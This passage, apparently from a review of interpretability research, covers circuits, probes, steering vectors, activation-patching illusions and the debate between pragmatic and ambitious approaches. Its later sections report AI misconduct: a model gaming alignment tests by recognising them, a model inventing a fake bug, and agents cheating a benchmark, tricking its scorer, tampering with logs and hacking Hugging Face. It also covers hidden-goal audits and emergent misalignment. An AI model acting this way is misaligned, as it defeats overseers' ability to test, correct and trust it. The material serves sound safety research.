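Addition has also led to disagreement about whether language models run algorithms at all. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied several models and concluded that they didn't. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an answer within a certain range, and add some support to the answers that fit. They called this a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that simple heuristics fed into more complex ones.

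"Estimate the size of the answer, work out the last digit, and combine them" is a high-level explanation of how a model does arithmetic, unless such an explanation has to be a procedure like the one taught in schools. It is short, and people can understand it. It also predicts that if the estimate were off by more than five and the last digit were right, the answer would tend to be off by exactly ten. Thousands of unrelated rules would be a much less useful explanation, so usefulness depends a lot on how well the heuristics fit together.

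Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case where circuit-level and high-level explanations fit together well. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model uses ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours. The model represents the months in a circle, so one might expect it to move six steps around the circle instead, much as the small networks in the previous section added numbers.

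Feucht and colleagues found evidence for this by copying the relevant part of the activations from the August question into an unrelated addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14. This worked for over 60% of questions about months, counting odd cases where the model answered 114 instead. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March but produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted them to months. Even when it got a question wrong, it had often added correctly. For "twenty months after October", it could reach 30 and then fail to find the right month.

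Disabling 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in this layer, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds to the sum in a repeating pattern, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. If the sum is 22, the neurons with period 2 register an even number, and those with periods 5, 10 and 20 register a remainder of 2. Those with periods 50 and 100 help distinguish 22 from 2 and 42.

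A single one of these neurons, such as the one that responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, looks like a heuristic. Together they represent a sum in an orderly way, so "heuristic" and "algorithm" may sometimes describe the same neurons at different scales. Feucht and colleagues also meet one of the stricter requirements for matching an algorithm to a network. They identified the repeating patterns using only ordinary addition problems, and changing the same patterns in questions about months changed the answer as predicted. For "four months after March", they could change the sum from 7 to 6 and expect "June". But they had to make the patterns ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer. They studied one model and one kind of question, and they didn't work out how the model gets from 14 to February.

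A 2025 study of line breaks is another case where a better description simplified the explanation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. They first found a family of features, each active over a different range of character counts. Listing these features and all their connections would have made the explanation long and fragmented, but the counts also lie along a single curve in activation space. Attention heads rotate this curve against a similar one for line width, which gives the number of characters left, and the model compares this with the length of the next word. For example, if six characters are left and the next word has nine, the model starts a new line.

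### Training networks with simpler circuits

Researchers can also try to train networks that are easier to explain, instead of improving the tools. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then gave the models a set of simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

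One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. People can follow every connection in this circuit, which is rare in an ordinary language model.

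However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable ordinary networks. It also isn't clear that circuits would stay simple in a much larger model. A circuit in a sparse network doesn't explain how an ordinary network does the same task, because the ordinary network may work differently. Gao and colleagues have tried training sparse networks to correspond to existing ordinary ones, but this work is at an early stage.

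### Where the difficulty comes from

Many of the failures come from the tools rather than the network. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement model on the same prompt in the same 18-layer network. They could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt with the newer kind, but only 37% with the older kind, in which each feature contributes to only one layer.

Holding attention fixed causes another failure of this kind. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the attribution graph traced its answer to a feature for text after option B, but did not show why B was right. The model had worked that out through attention, which the graph does not explain. Older work on induction heads explains some of the simpler cases that attribution graphs miss, so people can understand at least part of what the graphs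 leave out.

The tools can also divide a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger replacement models tended to have even narrower features. The study of line breaks suggests that some of these narrow features are parts of a simpler structure.

A simpler graph isn't always more accurate, though. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the older method showed a chain of seven steps in which similar features activated one another. The new method reduced this chain to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but hid a pattern in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. The original model may work that way.

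Some of the difficulty comes from the networks themselves. Almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied involved several routes to the answer, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and they call the complexity of even simple responses "massive". No tool could accurately show a single route where the model uses several. The sparse networks suggest that some of this complexity isn't needed for the task and results from how ordinary training arranges the weights. But sparse networks are less efficient, and the same arrangement may be part of what makes ordinary networks efficient, in which case engineers will be reluctant to give it up.

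When researchers expect each task to have one smallest circuit, made up of connections the model can't do without, the problem lies mainly in that standard. The results on GPT-2 and Pythia make this expectation unreasonable, but they weaken high-level claims less. Researchers can test whether a model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step by replacing it with "California", and the result can be the same for many different sets of connections. A looser standard would not help with the prompts for which researchers found no satisfying account. In one of them, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

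## Studies that begin with high-level concepts

Some researchers choose a concept first and then look for it in a model, whereas people who use attribution graphs start from the model's parts and look for concepts among them afterwards. For example, researchers might ask whether a model that plays a board game represents the board. They would look for a pattern in the activations that matches the board, then change the pattern to see whether the model's moves change too. This lets them test a claim about a large model without tracing a circuit, but they have to make sure that the pattern isn't an artifact of the search.

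### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer represents cats, they might record its activations for 1,000 pictures with cats and 1,000 without, and train the probe to tell them apart. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the picture as containing a cat if the total is above a threshold, so it measures how far the activations lie along one direction. Language researchers used probes widely between 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues say probing produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but warn that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from finding information there.

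In Olah's dog-head example, the standard warning about probes, the probe itself combines the layer's separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A more powerful probe can do more of the computation itself. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who knows German watching someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could tell from the letters registered in that person's brain whether they were looking at a German verb, even though the person couldn't tell. With no limit on the probe, this becomes the problem in the theorem about unrestricted maps.

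In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 92%. Its selectivity is the difference, only 5 points, so the 97% is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular non-linear probes had low selectivity and that linear ones did better. The control also affected which layer seemed to represent parts of speech better. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on the second were much more selective.

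A control task detects memorising, but not Olah's problem. A linear probe that adds up snout, fur and eyes is too simple to memorise random labels, so it would pass the control task even if the network doesn't use a dog-head feature. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it does. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that part of a model represents a concept only if removing or changing that part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

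### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can make one by subtracting the average activations for texts without a property from the average for texts with it. If two neurons average (3, 1) on cheerful texts and (1, 2) on gloomy ones, the vector is (2, −1). Adding it to an activation of (2, 2) gives (4, 1), which should make the model's next words more cheerful.

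Researchers can also steer a model with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The best-known example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction, because steering may push the activations into a state that no input would produce.

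### How a patch can create the effect it seems to find

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead people even when they copy values from real inputs. The rotation of Network C in an earlier section had the same problem. Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2·h2 + h3

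The input affects the output only through the third neuron, h3. The first neuron carries the input but has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where the network stores its input, and copies activations from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The patch can go wrong in four steps:

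1. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) for the base input and (5, 0, 5) for the source.
2. The researcher copies only the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally. The sum h1 + h2 is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the patch has to raise it by 4.
3. A patch along this direction changes both neurons by the same amount, so each goes up by 2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the researcher would expect from replacing the stored input.

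The researcher would conclude that the network stores its input in this direction, though h3 never changed. Copying h1 alone has no effect, and neither does copying h2 alone, because h2 is zero in both runs. The combination works because it lets the difference between the inputs, which appears only in h1, switch on h2.

Disconnected directions are common in real models. In GPT-2 small, each layer of 3,072 neurons passes its results to the rest of the model through 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues searched one such layer for a direction that encodes which of the two names in the name task comes first. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. For comparison, they searched the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They measured how much each patch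 reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
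| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The direction in the neurons loses most of its effect when the part of it that can't influence anything is removed, which would be strange if the model were using that direction. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. After further tests, Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful representation, and they think patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

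The illusion also affects claims about where models store facts. Researchers can edit the weights of one layer to change a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from Paris to Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain why other researchers found that edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

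### Othello and the choice of words

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In a 2023 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. After training on millions of random legal games, it produced an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts.

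The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best depth in the model, compared with about 25% on an untrained network, so their accuracy depended partly on what the model had learned. The researchers also changed the activations until the probe reported a different disc on a chosen square. The model's suggested moves then mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. The model seemed to represent the board non-linearly, which would have been a problem for anyone who treats features as directions.

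Later that year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. These probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. Adding a simple vector also turned "mine" into "yours" and changed the model's moves to match.

The first labels failed because they required the probe to compute an exclusive-or. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is about to move, or if it is yours and White is about to move. Suppose the network has one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is. A linear probe's totals for the two "black" cases then add up to the same number as its totals for the two "white" cases, so it can't put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. A probe with an extra layer can separate them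 because it can compute exclusive-or as Networks A and B do.

Most of the gap in this case therefore came from the terms the researchers used. Tracking piece colours would have helped the network little, because it always had to predict a move for whichever player was next, and the same rules apply to both. The original claim that the network represents the board still held, but the explanation of how it does so became simpler. When a linear probe fails, it may only be because researchers tested for the wrong property.

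The new labels didn't explain how the network computes who owns each disc. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, an online report from 2024, suggests that it uses many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One such rule, invented here as an example, might be "if the last move was on A4, and B4 was the opponent's and C4 was mine, then B4 is now mine". Together, these rules usually give the right board, without the network applying one general rule about trapped lines. "It keeps track of the board" is still a good description of what the network represents, but someone who inferred that it understands the rules as a person does might be surprised by its mistakes in unusual positions.

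### Character traits as directions

Two studies from 2025 applied this approach to a model's character. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues began with a trait, such as "evil", "sycophantic" or "prone to making things up", and a short description of it. A language model wrote pairs of instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, along with questions likely to reveal it. The researchers ran two open models, with seven and eight billion weights, under both kinds of instruction. They then took the average activations for answers with the trait and subtracted the average for answers without it.

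Adding the resulting vector made the models express the trait more, and subtracting it made them express it less. The trait could also be predicted before the model began its answer, because the activations' position along the vector at the end of the prompt correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. However, much of this correlation came from the difference between instructions that encouraged the trait and those that discouraged it, and the correlations were more modest among prompts of the same type. When models were trained further on flawed data, shifts along the vectors correlated with changes in behaviour at 0.76 to 0.97.

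Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in GPT-4o after such training than before. One of these features responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made the retrained models behave better. The high-level explanation is that training on bad code strengthens a general "toxic persona" that the model had already learned from its original training text.

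Both studies rely on correlations, comparisons between models, and steering in both directions, and neither traces a circuit. This is good evidence that the directions affect the traits, but weaker evidence of what the directions represent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a feature which is active when a model is sycophantic may mark a tendency in the model's behaviour, and that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, the "evil" vector could represent wanting to do harm, playing a villain as instructed, or a writing style common to both. Steering with the vector would raise the trait's score in all three cases. Tracing a circuit to find what activates the direction and what uses it would help to distinguish them.

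### Words a model could say but doesn't

Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), starts with a property taken from research on human consciousness. People can report some of what goes on in their brains, such as a plan for dinner, but not most of it, such as how they keep their balance. According to global workspace theory, the reportable part is information that the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same function in Claude models, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

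They first needed a way to identify the words a model is ready to output. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations alters the model's output at the current position and later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. At any point in the text, they can list the words whose directions are most active. The averaging is meant to pick out words the model could output in many situations, rather than those it is about to output in this one.

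When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the lens, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, replacing that step with a random alternative produced the alternative's answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

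This evidence is somewhat circular, because the researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's words. Changing the directions would therefore be expected to change the model's reports. The spider result is less circular, because the ant direction would be expected to make the model output "ant", but it output "6". The direction for "spider" might still have contained some information about "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps at different depths and found that swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer did.

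They also built separate probes for the unspoken steps without using the lens, and divided each one into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. They then made the same kind of swap with each part, on 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Share of the probe's variation | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The part within the lens directions | about 10–15% | 61% |
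| The remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The result in the last row suggests that even the remainder has most of its effect through the lens directions. This experiment is a stronger control than steering experiments usually have, because it tests the claimed route by blocking it.

Other tests show where the high-level description stops applying. Researchers swapped a model's "Spanish" direction for "French" and gave it a Spanish passage. The model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The line-breaking behaviour from the previous section gave a similar result. When the model was only wrapping text, no character count appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in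 the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of the line, the count appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues also present evidence from the weights, which is unusual for a study that starts from concepts. In the middle layers, the next layer of neurons amplifies the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. The study also identified the 1% of attention heads in those layers that best copy lens directions from one position in the text to another. Disabling these heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But it reduced the model's success at reporting a concept planted in its activations from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did no harm. These results support the claim that many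 parts of the network can read the same directions, but they don't describe a circuit, since nobody traced how the model gets from "spider" to 8.

The swaps also fail fairly often. In one test, the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, and 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers some other way, or its working representation of them doesn't line up with the directions for the number words. The lens also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single token.

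Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about the parallel but list differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and recurrent activity, in which signals loop back, keeps it there. The model largely lacks such loops. The commentators also asked for a test of sudden entry, and Gurnee and colleagues then blended the inputs for two countries in varying proportions. Activity in early layers changed gradually with the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through mostly settled on one country or the other. This fits the theory, but the swaps mainly support a weaker claim than a global workspace,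 which is that the model uses these directions as intermediate steps.

### From words to beliefs and goals

A list of active words leaves out much of what people want to know, such as whether a word reflects a belief or an intention. In one test, "fake" appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was reading emails that researchers had invented to see whether it would resort to blackmail, and the model had apparently recognised that something was fake. In another, "fake" appeared as Opus 4.6 decided to make up a software bug and present it as real. One has to read the rest of the transcript to tell these cases apart.

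Chalmers had argued a year earlier that interpretability should aim at this difference. Philosophers call states such as believing that it is raining, or wanting it to rain, propositional attitudes. Each combines an attitude with a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Identifying the active concepts doesn't reveal the proposition, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the attitude, since a system that believes a group of people is often refused loans is very different from one that has this as its goal.

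Chalmers proposes a "thought logger" that would take a full description of a system's computation and list the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it, so he would settle for the active or most important attitudes.

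A logger would need a theory of which internal states count as which attitudes. Such a theory would serve as a bridge law, and nobody has a complete one. Chalmers notes that most candidates rely on the information a state carries and on how the system uses it, as Harding's conditions for representation do. Probes test what information a state carries and interventions test how the system uses it, so concept-first researchers already apply rough versions of both criteria.

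Researchers still mostly lack ways to tell which concepts belong together and to read attitudes other than belief. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made a start on the first problem in 2024 by reading statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. They used one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name and country the model has bound together. As for other attitudes, researchers can train a probe for beliefs about Othello because they know where the discs are, but they have no comparable record of a model's goals to train on.

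Researchers can attribute beliefs and goals to AI systems without settling whether those systems have minds. Chalmers argues that a thermostat represents the temperature and aims at a certain setting, whatever one thinks about minds, and that a similarly undemanding notion would be enough for AI systems. But if a thermostat qualifies, saying that a model has a goal tells us little until someone specifies what the goal would make the model do in new situations.

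Another objection is that the computation already predicts everything the system does. Chalmers accepts this in principle but replies, much as Putnam did about the peg, that people couldn't follow a purely computational explanation, and that it would miss the reasons for an action and the patterns that many actions share. Dennett's real patterns wouldn't be enough for Chalmers, though, because Chalmers's logger has to find the attitudes in the system's internal states.

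A harder problem comes from the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the outside world. On a planet where a different liquid filled the seas, a person with the same brain would be thinking about that liquid instead of water. If this is right, even perfect knowledge of a network's weights and activations isn't enough to determine what it believes. Chalmers suggests giving the logger facts about the environment, or having it record descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". This is a real but fairly mild limit, similar to the one noted earlier, that a network's weights don't specify whether an output of 1 means yes.

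### Whether a high-level claim needs a circuit

Researchers can establish some high-level claims without identifying a circuit. The claim that Sonnet 4.5 uses "spider" as a step towards 8 is about whether a state exists and how it affects the answer, so researchers can establish it by reading the state, swapping it, and blocking the route they think it takes. Knowing which neurons turn "spider" into 8 would add detail, but it is hard to see how it could make the claim false. The claim about the Othello board is similar, and later circuit-level work did not overturn it.

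Showing that a network tracks the board doesn't establish how it does so. It could use one general rule or hundreds of local ones, and changing the discs represented in its activations won't distinguish them unless someone finds a position where the two give different boards. Researchers could search for such positions by trial and error, but knowing the local rules would tell them where to look.

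Studies that start from high-level concepts have the most trouble showing that something is absent. The lens didn't show the character count even while the model was using it to break lines, and the circuit study had found the count by other means. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without the lens showing any sign of it. Finding nothing about deception among a model's active words is some evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone, but it doesn't rule deception out.

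Even when a claim needs low-level support, it may need only a little. Makelov and colleagues exposed the false direction in GPT-2 small using a single matrix, the outgoing weights of one layer. They removed the part of the direction that those weights map to zero. Anyone with access to a model's weights can run that check in the same layer of neurons, and it takes far less work than tracing the circuit for the whole task.

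## What explanations at each level have been used for

People who build and test language models want to predict what a model will do, detect a problem, repair it, or certify that the model won't do something dangerous. They seldom need to know everything about how the model works. The gap between circuit-level and high-level explanations limits them only when one of these tasks requires an explanation they can't get.

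Barez and colleagues reviewed research up to mid-2026 with these uses in mind. Many interpretability studies are based on the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer, which the reviewers call "largely untested". They sort the field into six programmes and use their judgement, rather than measurements, to rate how well each one copes with large models and with models that try to deceive their examiners.

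| Programme | Aim | Copes with large models | Robust to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems that researchers can study now, by any method that works | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand completely how a network computes | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and representations form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and steer what a model learns | Medium | Unknown |
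| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Have AI systems do the analysis | Medium | Low |

No programme rates highly on both. The most active dispute is between pragmatic and ambitious researchers, and some critics would put much less effort into studying circuits.

### Whether to start from the top or the bottom

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the critics' case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for the website AI Frontiers. They point out that meteorologists don't follow individual molecules and that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. A short account also tends to leave out rare cases, which are often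 the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with a list of techniques that raised hopes and then disappointed. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

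Not everything on the list counts against circuits. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but they can look much the same after someone randomizes layers of the network. That is a serious flaw, but saliency maps were never meant to describe a mechanism.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. Steering with persona vectors is one example. Hendrycks and colleagues have used the approach to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge, so he has a stake in its success. He and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation.

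But the objection about rare cases also applies to this approach. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks related to, but different from, the ones researchers made them for.

A month before Hendrycks and Hiscott's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more work on circuits in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and other faults. He said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As evidence of progress, he cited the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan shows blood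 flow in regions of the brain and can't trace a thought through individual neurons, so the comparison favours their own approach.

Other optimists have written about scepticism more generally. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes very rapid technical progress and a fast-growing number of successes. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* makes a similar case, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in that view. A count of successes is weak evidence for optimism unless the methods also outperform simpler ones.

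### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a comparison in 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks (wordings that get around a model's safety training). They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage, because a probe that could use only a few readable features seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples and so should have coped better with unfamiliar prompts.

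Researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a harmful request but asked the model only to repeat it in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2, a model with nine billion weights, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to have lost relevant information, because a linear probe did worse on its reconstruction of the activations than on the originals.

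Smith and colleagues don't know why the autoencoder did worse than the linear probe. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe was combining many concepts. Or the model may have such a concept, but the autoencoder failed to learn it. Which explanation is right matters a lot to someone who wants to know how the model works, but a company that only wants to block harmful prompts can use the linear probe without knowing the answer.

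The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers could then fix the data before comparing the probes. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods were about as good at this sort of check, and that adding autoencoders to a collection of simpler probes gave no consistent improvement.

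In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Smith and colleagues' team has since deprioritized autoencoders. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team still considers them good for finding things nobody thought to look for. It thinks researchers who already know what they want to find are better off collecting examples of it.

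### Searching for a hidden goal

A hidden goal is harder to detect because nobody knows what examples to collect. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have one and asked teams of researchers to discover it. The teams used different techniques, and Amodei reports that several succeeded, some of them making productive use of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind counts the exercise among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

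So internal tools can help find a flaw that nobody has described in advance. The exercise is weaker evidence that the tools are necessary, because a team that used them might have succeeded without them, by questioning the model or reading its training data. People had also planted the goal. A goal that developed by itself during training might be harder to recognise, and investigators would have no known answer to check their findings against.

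Researchers have since had AI agents do the auditing. Some of these agents could use activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that these and other current tools for examining a model's internals did not clearly help the agents. An agent can already learn a good deal just by writing prompts and studying the replies.

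### A safety test that stopped measuring safety

Anthropic used internal evidence when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

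The internal evidence that the model recognised the tests is a good reason to distrust its original 0% score, but the 8% is not a precise replacement. Subtracting the vector removed only part of the model's awareness, so the true rate could be higher. It might also have changed the model in other ways, perhaps by making it less careful in general, in which case the true rate could be lower. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

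The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice to work with broad patterns of activity, but it is also some evidence against the view that looking inside models has little practical value.

Google DeepMind uses the case to argue for pragmatic interpretability. Its team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering but now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that resemble those people expect in future ones. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including plain prompting, and to develop new ones only when those fail. The team still sees partial successes in older work, but it expects the remaining errors of sparse autoencoders to persist. It also finds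 that models increasingly reason in long chains and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. Wiblin, who interviewed team member Neel Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

Proxy tasks can mislead people too. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would do well on a test full of such models but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an online review that broadly supports the approach, objects that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy no longer tracked the real problem. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that researchers tend to neglect understanding once they have a number to improve. Understanding the mechanism better can help researchers notice that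 a proxy has gone wrong, but so can a more varied set of tests.

### Explaining and predicting behaviour by motive

High-level explanations are also useful after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why, and report on this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

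According to Greenblatt's 2026 summary, the agents took less than four hours to develop a universal cheat for ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes joined discussions on an unauthorised message board.

The explanation "they wanted the scorer to accept their cheats" gives a motive that connects actions that would otherwise look unrelated. People can check it without tracing a circuit, by comparing it with what the agents did and wrote. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added two numbers, but days of coordinated work towards one result are much better evidence of an aim than a single statement.

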